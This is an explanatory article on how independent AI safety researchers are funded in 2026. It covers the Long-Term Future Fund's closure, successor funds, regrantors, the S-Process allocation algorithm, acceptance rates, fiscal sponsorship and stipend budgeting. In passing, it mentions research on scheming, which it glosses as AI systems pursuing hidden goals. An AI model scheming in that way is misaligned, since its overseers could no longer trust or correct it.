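# How independent AI safety researchers are funded: stipends, small grants and milestone-based programmes

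## Who are independent AI safety researchers, and who pays them?

An independent AI safety researcher works on making advanced AI systems safe without a salaried post at a university, company or research institute. Some work alone, others in small informal teams. Most live on grants. A charity or private donor covers their rent, food and computing for some months, and they apply again before the money runs out. The grants are small by the standards of science funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the main funders for nine years, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each.

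Much of their research is on alignment or interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines alignment research as work on how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. Methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones, so alignment researchers combine experiments on existing systems with theory about future ones.

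Interpretability is the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers look for the concepts these numbers represent so they can predict, monitor or change what the model does. In 2025 the most widely studied tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's activations into parts that people can interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) asked researchers to look beyond it. A person can do a fair amount of this work with a laptop, some rented computing and a freely downloadable model, which helps explain why people without a laboratory take it up.

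Many independent researchers are changing career. A software engineer moving into safety research, for example, needs some months to learn the field and produce work that an employer can judge, and evenings rarely provide enough time. Joel Becker, one of the grantmakers to whom the charity Manifund gives a budget, granted about $32,000 for a three-month career transition of this kind in September 2025, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Other researchers are between posts, finishing a paper after a fellowship has ended and before their next job starts.

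Other independent researchers have a research agenda that no employer backs. John Wentworth, who has long worked on alignment theory outside any laboratory, is a well-known example. EA Funds' *December 2021* grant report highlights $50,000 for his research, a grant that the LTFF's managers recommended to a private donor and did not pay from the fund. Some donors also value independence itself, since a researcher on a company's payroll is badly placed to criticise the company. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* lists supporting independent voices among the fund's purposes, and estimates that ten person-years of work, split between career changers and independent researchers, would cost about $1 million. At that rate the average LTFF grant would fund one person for about five months, though the average includes grants to organisations and some grants from years when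 costs were lower.

### What each kind of payment obliges a researcher to do

A stipend pays a person's living costs for a fixed period, without an employment contract. The recipient tells the funder what they plan to work on and may have to submit a report at the end. A stipend is unconditional if the funder will not withhold the money when results fall short, even if a report is required.

A project grant funds a specific piece of work rather than a person. It has a plan and a budget, which may include computing and travel as well as pay. The holder must spend the money on that plan or ask before changing it.

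A fellowship combines a stipend with a programme. The fellow attends with a cohort for a set term and usually works with a mentor or towards a final presentation. For example, the Generator Residency in Berkeley, which New_ Public's *Bulletin Board* advertised in November 2026, pays $8,500 a month between January and April 2027 to people exploring projects that would bring others into AI safety.

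An employer who pays a salary can direct the work from day to day, and in return owes the employee notice and whatever else the law and the contract require. Under a contract for services, the client pays for something specific, such as a piece of software or a report, and can refuse to pay if it is not delivered.

In practice these categories overlap. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Manifund's grantmakers, gave $10,000 in August 2025 and another $10,000 in September for three months of full-time programming on Inspect, a toolkit for testing language models. These payments were called grants, but they look much like contracts. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call let applicants include their own salaries in a project budget for six months to two years, so a researcher could live on a project grant for its whole term. When it comes to milestones, meaning results agreed in advance that the funder checks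 along the way, the name of the payment matters less than whether any of the money depends on what the researcher produces.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its closure

When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017, few other funders made grants for AI safety. It was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The fund could support any work meant to improve the long-term future, but in its last years it dealt mostly with risks from AI.

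The Long-Term Future Fund ran on very little staff time. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, most of its managers worked on it for three to ten hours a week around other jobs, while EA Funds had a single full-time employee, Caleb Parikh. *Reflections* also argues that taking applications all year helped the fund a lot by bringing in projects that other funders never saw.

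In 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the income of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The next year, the LTFF set out to depend less on Open Philanthropy. Unsure how much it could raise elsewhere, it put on hold about two-fifths of the grants that had already met its standard for funding.

On 11 August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they would close it. Parikh, who led the fund, gave the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, but stressed that he spoke for himself and that his colleagues might disagree with some of what he wrote. He wrote that the field had changed. Other grantmakers now ran large programmes for technical research and career changes, and there was talk of billions of dollars in donations from employees of AI companies.

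He wanted more of the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate and to act on them fast, and he did not believe that a shortage of evaluation hours was the main thing holding that money back. He thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to acquire that ability, because full-time grantmakers spend so little time near technical work or building organisations. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who did such work themselves and made grants on the side, but by 2026 several of these managers valued their other work more highly than grantmaking.

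The remaining reason affects independent researchers most directly. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, and some of the grants Parikh was keenest on created legal difficulties or reputational risks for CEA. He said these included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy. Most LTFF grants caused no such difficulty, he said, but he had still found himself limiting what he considered to what CEA could comfortably process. A small stipend for one person can require as much legal care as a much larger grant to a university, which is a burden for any charity that pays individuals. Parikh added that such grants remain within the successor fund's scope and that CEA is trying to make them easier.

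The managers split the money left in the account, with about three-quarters ($2.8 million) going to existing applicants and similar projects chosen by the old team, and about $0.9 million going to start a new fund. Parikh said the new team did not take on the LTFF name because the LTFF's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and a different team ought to earn its own.

The new fund, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, with grants above $300,000 rare. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full time. This is the opposite of Parikh's approach, and it has some merit for small grants. Parikh himself conceded that dedicated staff are better at handling large numbers of them. At the launch,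 EA Funds declined to promise response times. It committed to publishing a first quarterly report, with figures on its performance, before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those reports.

Independent researchers should temper their hopes for the new fund, because it is small and its rationale favours new organisations. Its seed money of about $1 million would pay for ten researcher-years by the LTFF's old rule of thumb, but only if all of it went to individuals, which it will not. EA Funds argues that the field has built plenty of courses and fellowships to develop people but has done too little to start the organisations that would employ them. That argument favours someone who wants $25,000 to test an idea for a new group over someone who wants a third year of stipend to carry on alone, though the second applicant may still get the money.

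The LTFF distributes most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors review the same applications and split the cost of projects that more than one of them wants to fund. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who also heads the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, launched it in summer 2026. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to pay out $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million from the LTFF. If the LTFF contributed that much, the old team had roughly $0.8 million of its share left for grants through its normal process.

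Even the lower figure for that round is more than two-fifths of what the LTFF gave away in nine years. Applications closed on 22 August, and by November Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had reported that the grants were settled. Further rounds should follow about every three months, and applicants to the next one should hear back around 22 January 2027.

A person with no institution can apply for funding. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable, meaning a charity receives and administers the grant for them. The page also warns that sending money to some countries, particularly Russia and India, is nearly impossible.

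The last of the successors, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), already existed. Some of the LTFF's managers will continue making grants through it part time. The ARM Fund planned to contribute about $2 million of its own money to the first Lightcone round.

Like the LTFF, Longview Philanthropy's public Emerging Challenges Fund is closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Longview's other fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* page, but it makes grants at its managers' discretion, so it is of little use to researchers looking for a fund to apply to.

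### The funders in December 2026

Regrantors come closest to the LTFF's old practice of paying individuals small sums. A regrantor spends a budget from a donor at their own discretion. Manifund's 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, an average of about $15,000 each. Some are much smaller, such as the $900 Ryan Kidd gave for a student to present interpretability work at a conference and the $500 he gave for an emergency trip to another.

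Still, most of the money doesn't go to lone researchers. In the budget year from spring 2025 to June 2026, the eight best-funded projects received about $1.1 million of the $2.0 million spent, and none of them was a lone researcher's. When Hobbhahn gave $25,000 to Habryka's organisation, he remarked that he had meant his budget for individuals who study scheming (AI systems pursuing hidden goals).

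Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend about $40 million over five months through its 2025 call for technical safety research, more than the LTFF spent in its entire existence. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Newcomers to the field could apply, but Coefficient Giving directed individuals who wanted to build a career in safety to a separate programme, Career Development and Transition Funding. Applications to the main call closed in April 2025, though late ones were accepted for a few more months.

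Government funders mostly expect applicants to belong to an institution. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with foreign governments, companies and charities, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* refers to host organisations and to "individuals affiliated with eligible organisations", which suggests that unaffiliated researchers had to find an affiliation first. The institute had promised another round for the summer, but it later replaced that promise on its *The Alignment Project* page with a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though more academic grants should follow.

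On paper, research institutes that make grants are more open to individuals. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, accepts them, but in its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call it strongly favours people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and it seeks projects driven mainly by AI. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, names independent researchers among the people it supports. But according to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to evaluate more, and the four grants listed there all went to people at universities.

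AI companies also give money, though seldom to individuals. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors backed the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, all organisations, which together received more than $5 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project also reached researchers through institutions.

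| Type | Funder | Size of grant | Open to a person without an institution? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fund | EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Yes | Accepts applications at any time |
| Open fund | AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2 million planned for the first Lightcone round | Yes, through Lightcone Commons | Active, with part-time managers |
| Shared platform | Lightcone Commons | No set size; $15–25 million expected in round one | Yes, with fiscal sponsorship for charitable work | Round one settled; next answers due January 2027 |
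| Regrantors | Manifund | From under $1,000 to $200,000; average about $15,000 | Yes | Grants recorded up to June 2026 |
| Large foundation | Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical safety call | $50,000–$5 million | In part; career changers had a separate programme | Closed in 2025 |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Apparently only with a host organisation | Closed; similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
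| Institute | Foresight Institute, AI Nodes | Typically $30,000–$100,000 | Yes, with strong preference for in-person members | Closed 31 October 2026; review takes about three months |
| Institute | FAR.AI | Not stated; $12 million in total | Yes, but only on an expert's nomination | No open call as of June 2026 |
| AI companies | Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Average above $450,000 among 11 recipients | No individual among the 11 | Remaining money reserved for narrow projects |

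Several of these programmes get money from the same donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the biggest donors in the first Lightcone round, has been the main donor to the older Survival and Flourishing Fund, and helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is another big donor in the Lightcone round, and Habryka credits Coefficient Giving with arranging more than a billion dollars of Moskovitz's grants. Coefficient also supplied the $12 million that FAR.AI gives away and a large share of the LTFF's income in 2022. A researcher who applies to five of these programmes may be seeking money from only two donors. The programmes can still reach different decisions, because the donors leave much of the choosing to others. Habryka says Tallinn recruits advisers who disagree with one another and gives them a lot of latitude.

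## How is it decided who gets a grant?

Because donors delegate so much, an independent researcher's chances depend a good deal on who decides and how. AI safety funders use four main methods. A fund's managers may judge applications together, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did until it closed. A regrantor may decide alone. A funder may post applications online for anyone to comment on. Or several donors may combine their evaluators' rankings with an algorithm called the S-Process.

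### Fund managers judging open applications

The LTFF's managers turned down the weakest or least relevant applications without a full evaluation, which funders call a desk rejection. Each of the others went to one manager, who investigated it. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on sixteen months of the fund's grants, explains some of these decisions, which depended heavily on the individual manager's judgement. Oliver Habryka recommended $100,000 towards two years of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on alignment without having engaged much with the research. He found it dense and knew of nobody who could explain it to him simply, so he relied on good references and her contributions to other online discussions. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, recommended $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast on AI risk. She had liked earlier episodes and did not look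 closely at the applicant's survey data.

The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some of the same managers still make grants, averages such judgements. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a principal investigator writes up the benefits, drawbacks and cost of each proposal and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the application and the write-up and add their own scores. If the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3, the fund approves the grant and sends it to other reviewers for due diligence.

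Averaging the scores favours proposals that everyone quite likes. A proposal with three scores of 3 would pass, but one with scores of 5, 1 and 0 would average 2 and fail, even though one manager thought it outstanding. The investigator also has more influence than the other managers, because they read the investigator's write-up before they score.

### One regrantor deciding alone

A regrantor on Manifund can fund a project without anyone else agreeing that it is good. The researcher posts a proposal on Manifund's site, sometimes at a regrantor's request. The regrantor decides how much to give, and Manifund handles the payment. In October 2023, for example, the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious and would otherwise have spent the time applying for jobs. In November 2025, Becker and another regrantor gave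 about $21,000 to a project called "Fund thebes' model tinkering".

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends using part-time grantmakers, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than the last $100,000 of a professional's budget. Part-timers can start with the few opportunities they know best, while a professional with a large budget has to move on to less promising ones.

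Regranting works less well for researchers whom no regrantor knows. They may never be considered, so regranting has no acceptance rate to compare with a fund's. It also relies largely on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest. For example, Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Habryka's organisation while her employer was working with it on new projects, which she mentioned in her public comment on Manifund.

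### Public applications with open comment

In summer 2026 a new platform, grantmaking.ai, tried making grants in public. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, put up $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, open to both individuals and organisations. Anyone could read most of each application and add comments or endorsements. Three Manifund regrantors, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, reviewed the applications, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

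The first payments went out around 17 July, just days after the 13 July deadline for priority review. By 5 August, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page, 18 projects had received $557,800 and another eight had pending offers worth $239,650. The 26 grants and offers average about $31,000. Roughly $200,000 remained, and the commenters' share could account for half of that. The page does not list rejected applications, so an acceptance rate cannot be calculated from it.

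According to notes beside the grants, Leech alone recommended six of them, and Kidd and Abramovitch jointly recommended another. In those six cases, an open process ended with one person's recommendation, much as regranting does.

Public comments can also make reviewers less independent of one another. In the discussion under *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), Ethan Cole warned that reviewers might follow the first few comments or a well-known name, and suggested collecting their initial views privately. Matt Brooks, who led the platform's development, replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence of a proposal's merit when they have read one another's scores.

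Public comments on a grant application can affect the applicant's later fundraising. Manifund believes that early comments from two of its regrantors helped Timaeus, a research group, raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A sceptical comment could presumably make it harder for an applicant to raise money elsewhere.

### The S-Process

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, which Habryka's team and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The S stands for "simulation" because the software lets donors and evaluators simulate what would happen if the donors trusted different people (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

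Each evaluator ranks projects as if they were the only funder in the round. They consider amounts as well as merit, because a project usually needs its first dollars more than its last. The first $30,000 might pay a researcher's rent and food for six months, while the next $30,000 buys computing they could manage without. Evaluators record this as a curve, which SFF calls a marginal value function. Comparing the curves gives an order of funding, such as one project up to $30,000, then another up to $60,000, then more for the first.

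Donors can rank projects in the same way, and they can also rank evaluators. A donor might give her first $200,000 through the evaluator she trusts most and split anything above that between him and a second evaluator. To help donors choose, evaluators write up their reasons and debate one another, sometimes on video. Habryka suggests that a donor who knows none of the evaluators set aside about 10 hours to choose among them, and that a donor who wants to pick projects directly set aside 50.

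The algorithm then follows two rules described in *Lightcone Commons*. Each participant funds what they value most. When several want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

Suppose donor A is giving away $80,000 and donor B $40,000. One researcher wants a stipend, a small team wants to run a workshop, and a programmer wants to build a testing tool. Donor A's evaluator would fund the stipend up to $30,000 and then the workshop up to $60,000. Donor B's evaluator would fund the stipend up to $45,000 and then the tool up to $50,000.

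Both donors want to pay for the first $30,000 of the stipend. A is giving twice as much overall, so she pays $20,000 of it and B pays $10,000. Only B wants to fund more of the stipend, so he pays the next $15,000 alone. A has $60,000 left, which covers the workshop, and B's last $15,000 goes to the tool.

| Project | Donor A pays | Donor B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $20,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
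| Workshop | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Testing tool | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

If the donors had acted separately, A would have given the stipend $30,000 and B would have spent his whole $40,000 on it. The researcher would have received $25,000 more than even B thought worthwhile, the workshop would have fallen $10,000 short, and the tool would have got nothing. A project can also get too little money when each donor waits to see whether the other will pay. The team at Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner that Habryka's organisation ran in 2023, called this "donor-chicken".

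A donor can still gain by hiding what he wants. If B claimed to have no interest in the stipend, only A would fund it, with $30,000, and B could put all his money into the tool. The researcher would get $15,000 less and the workshop $10,000 less. An evaluator who has taken part in four SFF rounds acknowledges in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the system somewhat, but only in ways that others would notice.

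This method clearly suits a researcher with an unusual agenda better than averaging does. One enthusiastic evaluator is enough if a donor trusts that evaluator, and nobody can veto the grant. The proposal that scored 5, 1 and 0 would have a good chance.

The drawback of Lightcone Commons is that applications get uneven attention. A screening team reads every one, but evaluators can ignore whatever lies outside their field, so a topic that interests none of them may get no serious assessment. Habryka chose this arrangement after seeing the strain at SFF, where evaluators had to look at every application. In SFF's 2026 round, each evaluator was expected to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes on each. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* reports that its author, one of the evaluators, spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still thought the process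 was breaking down.

The choice of evaluators therefore matters a great deal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve evaluators and a single donor, Jaan Tallinn. Lightcone Commons has several donors, who may bring their own evaluators, and Habryka selects the rest. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so an evaluator earns $20,000 on $1 million. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors.

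Donors can also give selected people a budget for immediate grants, which helps applicants who cannot wait three months. If one of these grantors gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the same project $30,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget and the researcher receives the other $20,000. *Lightcone Commons* predicted few such grants in the first round. Habryka hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money within two weeks.

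### Acceptance rates

| Programme | Applications | Grants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | No total given; averaged 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023 | 327 paid | 37.4%, or 50.0% without desk rejections |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | More than 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| AI Safety Fund, later cohort | More than 100 | 11 | Under 11% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |

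The two LTFF rates imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications. It is less certain how many applications the rates cover. Bergal and colleagues' monthly averages add up to nearly 1,200 applications, and 37.4% of those would be about 440 grants, well above the 327 paid. Some approved grants had not yet been paid, and the rate may also exclude withdrawn or undecided applications.

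For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute judged every proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. It then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board picked the 60 winners. Most rejections came at the first stage, which about one applicant in eight passed.

The Frontier Model Forum chose the AI Safety Fund's 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. ACX Grants, which the blog Astral Codex Ten runs, covers many subjects besides AI safety. Some of its rejections had little to do with quality. The blog's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that many of the 612 unsuccessful applicants had great ideas, but that the programme lacked money, had conflicts of interest or could not evaluate the work deeply enough.

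The LTFF's much higher acceptance rate doesn't show that its standards were lower, because it made many small grants to individuals, while the Alignment Project made larger ones through institutions. A fund's acceptance rate also depends on how much money it has. When donations fell at the end of 2022, the LTFF's managers raised their standard so much that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have failed it, by their own ratings. Some proposals rejected in 2023 might therefore have been funded a year earlier.

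### Paying someone who has no institution

Once a grant is awarded, paying it to an individual researcher takes a charity more work than paying another charity, which is already legally obliged to spend its money on charitable purposes. An individual has no such duty, so the payer must establish that the work itself is charitable, set terms and keep evidence of what the money was for. Otherwise, the payment may look like a private gift, which a charity is not allowed to make. In the United States, donors also get no tax deduction for giving money directly to an individual.

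Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity takes on this burden. It checks that the work qualifies, pays the researcher and keeps the records. Habryka's organisation acts as the sponsor on Lightcone Commons, while Lightspeed Grants used an outside sponsor, Hack Club Bank. Manifund offers fiscal sponsorship to its regrantors. Even the LTFF depended on a sponsor in 2023, because EA Funds was then a fiscally sponsored project of the Effective Ventures charities.

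A sponsor cannot pay for research that does not count as charitable. Lightcone Commons can contract through a company with recipients that are not charities, but some of its donors can make only charitable grants. A sponsor also takes on legal and reputational risk, so it may turn down a grant that the donor and the evaluator both want. Habryka reserves the right to refuse any grant that would pass through his organisation. Caleb Parikh ran into the same limit at the LTFF.

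### Company money and independence

Some funding for independent research comes from the companies whose systems the researchers study. OpenAI's $7.5 million made up roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's total. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the programme to fund more projects that had already passed review.

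This is believable for the first round, because a government institute ran the selection and experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its gift. The money probably paid for proposals further down an existing list.

The statement comes from the donor, OpenAI, and covers only one round. It doesn't rule out other kinds of influence. Even if nobody at OpenAI sees an application, organisers who hope for another gift may avoid topics that would annoy the company, and researchers who hope for another grant may soften critical findings. Still, the Alignment Project is more independent of AI companies than the AI Safety Fund is. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, has managed that fund since 2025.

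Company wealth also reaches researchers through individuals. Manifund reports that many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI laboratories, and it now wants them to fund part of their own budgets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Researchers could lose their funding in a market crash even if no donor interfered with their work.

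### The dispute over what is scarce

Berger's $40 billion forecast is conditional and covers all causes, so AI safety would get only part of it. But even 1% would be $400 million a year, more than ten times what the LTFF gave away in nine years. In 2026 funders disagreed about what would stop them from spending that much well.

The team behind grantmaking.ai thinks the main shortage is of people to evaluate grants. The nine minutes SFF spends on each application support this view, as does Astral Codex Ten's inability to assess some ideas properly. If the team is right, researchers should make themselves easy to evaluate, with public work, named references and a proposal a stranger can follow. They would also gain from shared applications and published reviews, which save each funder from starting again.

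Parikh thinks that judgement is scarcer than evaluators' time. The grant to Kosoy may illustrate his point, since Habryka could have spent another week on her application and still been unable to assess the mathematics. On this view, a larger grantmaking staff would do little for someone with an unfamiliar agenda. That person needs to find an evaluator who understands the subject and has money to give.

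The Transformative AI Fund thinks the field is short of organisations able to use the money, which is the least encouraging view for people who want to keep working alone. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave this view some support before the 2026 debate. He acknowledged that a lack of grantmakers had held his programme back, but he had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. An evaluator in SFF's 2026 round had a different experience, writing in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that they would gladly have seen their choices receive vastly more money than was available.

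All three shortages may be real, but for individual stipends the strongest case is for a shortage of evaluators' time. An evaluator who spends ten hours on a $30,000 stipend allocates a hundredth as much money as one who spends ten hours on a $3 million grant to an institute. A funder with too few evaluators therefore has a reason to neglect stipends first.

### Vetting before a grant and checking after it

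A funder who chooses carefully has less need to check on the work later. When Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's alignment research, the LTFF had already given Turner three grants of about $30,000 each between 2020 and 2022. Habryka was not excited by the research direction, but he explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues that Turner had done high-quality work within it and had produced more insight than he had expected. Habryka already had several years of evidence about whether Turner could do good research, so he would probably have learned little more about that from a progress check three months into the new grant.

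Vetting can't replace every later check, because funders can't tell from it whether a promising approach will fail or a researcher will lose interest halfway through. Some funders also have little information at the start. They learn more from a check during the grant when the applicant is a newcomer and an evaluator spent nine minutes on the proposal.

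## What goes into the budget of a small grant?

Funders settle the size of a grant after an evaluator decides to back the researcher, normally starting from a budget the applicant proposed. At the LTFF, the manager in charge of the application adjusted this budget where necessary, and then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the total.

A budget can have just one item. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $1,500 LTFF grant to Joshua Clymer, who needed only rented processors for his first technical project in AI safety. They also describe a $121,575 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. About $71,000 of it was his stipend for a year, and the remaining $50,000 or so was for contractors and other expenses.

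### The lines of a budget

The living stipend is usually the largest item in the budget. An employer pays part of an employee's payroll tax and often contributes to health insurance and a pension, but a researcher on a grant pays for all of this out of the stipend. A stipend of $60,000 is therefore worth less than a salary of $60,000. Oliver Habryka estimated that self-employed people need 20% to 40% more than employees to make up the difference.

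Funders generally leave tax to the recipient. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) says only that tax rules vary by country and recommends asking a professional. Applicants therefore have to decide how much they need after tax and calculate how much to request.

Health insurance matters most in countries where people buy their own. A researcher in Britain can rely on the National Health Service, while one in the United States may pay several hundred dollars a month for a policy. Pension contributions are easier to forget, because the effects of leaving them out don't appear for decades.

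For most technical researchers, computing means renting graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour. Software and model access is a separate cost, which includes storage, coding tools and payments to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, who usually charge for their models by the amount of text processed. These costs can be significant even for people who run no experiments. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small non-profit that maintains websites for the field, received $99,330 from the LTFF. It allocated $66,000 to stipends and the remaining third to software, web domains and other expenses.

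Some researchers work from home, but others rent a desk, partly to be around other people. Travel money usually pays for a conference or a visit to collaborators. The LTFF paid $1,500 for one researcher to attend a symposium on AI safety in Oxford. In 2023 it gave a team of five led by Alexander Turner $115,411 for stipends, travel and office space.

A small grant may cover stipends for collaborators or fees for contractors hired for one task. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already published research online about steering language models when the LTFF gave them $40,000 to turn it into academic papers with the help of outside writers.

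A fiscal sponsor usually keeps a percentage of the grant. Applicants often miscalculate this fee. A researcher who needs $50,000 after a 5% fee should ask for $52,632, because the sponsor takes its 5% from the whole award. Adding 5% to $50,000 gives $52,500, which leaves the researcher $125 short.

Overhead is the part of a grant that pays for administration rather than the research itself. The Foresight Institute may fund it, depending on the kind of organisation, but caps it at 10% of direct research costs. A lone researcher has little overhead in this sense and does better to list a desk or an accountant's bill separately in the detailed, itemised budget the institute asks for.

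A contingency covers costs the plan missed. It is easiest to justify for experiments, since some will fail for mundane reasons and have to be rerun. Funders may be less willing to accept a contingency on the stipend, because researchers know their rent in advance.

### How funders set stipends

LTFF managers based stipends on what applicants could earn elsewhere, according to Caleb Parikh in the report by Bergal and colleagues. They commonly offered about 70% of what they expected the applicant to earn for similar work in industry, in the place where the applicant planned to live, especially if the applicant was new and unproven. If the applicant's request was close to this figure, the manager granted it. Otherwise, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

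For an engineer who could earn $120,000 a year in industry, 70 per cent of salary is $84,000 a year, or $42,000 for six months. The LTFF would probably have accepted a request for $40,000 and questioned one for $70,000. If the engineer had asked for $25,000, it might well have paid that amount.

Parikh defended this method, saying that many recipients had excellent prospects in industry and that a few could earn more than $400,000 a year for similar research at an AI company. Grants also came without health insurance, an office or much security. Habryka wanted a standard that applicants could work out for themselves without haggling. He thought it should be high enough to stop good researchers from leaving for industry, but low enough to discourage people who mainly wanted an income without much supervision.

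Habryka also believed in paying self-employed people 20% to 40% extra, so the rule was less precise than it looks. For the engineer, that would raise $84,000 to between $101,000 and $118,000, which is almost the full industry salary. Habryka cited both principles when he explained Turner's one-year stipend of $220,000. It is unclear how often other managers added this extra.

When the LTFF published the rule in 2023, one reader objected that academic pay was the right comparison, because most individual recipients were doing academic research, and pointed to the University of California's salary scale. Another replied that professors also get prestige, tenure and power over their graduate students, none of which a small fund can offer. Others doubted the figures, because the scale covered ten campuses, many of them in cheaper places than Berkeley, and left out income from consulting. One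 person looked up a computer science professor at Berkeley and found a salary above $300,000, while another found about $150,000 for a more junior one.

These replies deal with professors, but few people living on small grants would otherwise be professors. A more realistic academic comparison is a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, who has no tenure and little power. The best defence of industry pay is that many recipients would otherwise go into industry. An engineer who leaves a software company for 70% of the old salary is already making a sacrifice, but the same amount may be much more than the fund needs to offer a graduate choosing between a grant and a doctorate.

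The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the field, collapsed in 2022, after which many projects could no longer afford their previous stipends. Habryka considered setting stipends much lower, though he was very unsure about it. Lower stipends would lose some talented people but help funders survive another shock.

The LTFF's rule has no official standing now that the fund has closed, but applicants can still use it to choose a starting figure and justify that figure if asked.

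### What researchers have received

Applicants can also look at previous awards. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that its funds recommended between 2017 and 2025, and anyone can download it as a spreadsheet. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund will continue to add its public grants to the database. Awards cover different lengths of time, so they are easier to compare as monthly rates.

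The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or $6,667 a month, to develop language-model tools for alignment research. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 in February 2023 for six months of theoretical research, or $5,000 a month. Yuxiao Li received $35,000, plus $10,000 for computing. If the award covered six months, the stipend was $5,833 a month and the computing budget was $1,667 a month.

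Other LTFF stipends varied much more. Iván Godoy received $6,000, or $1,000 a month, for six months of full-time study and research, during which he planned to start a group in Buenos Aires. Turner's $220,000 came to more than $18,000 a month. Some of this gap reflects experience and the cost of living, and some presumably reflects what each person thought to ask for.

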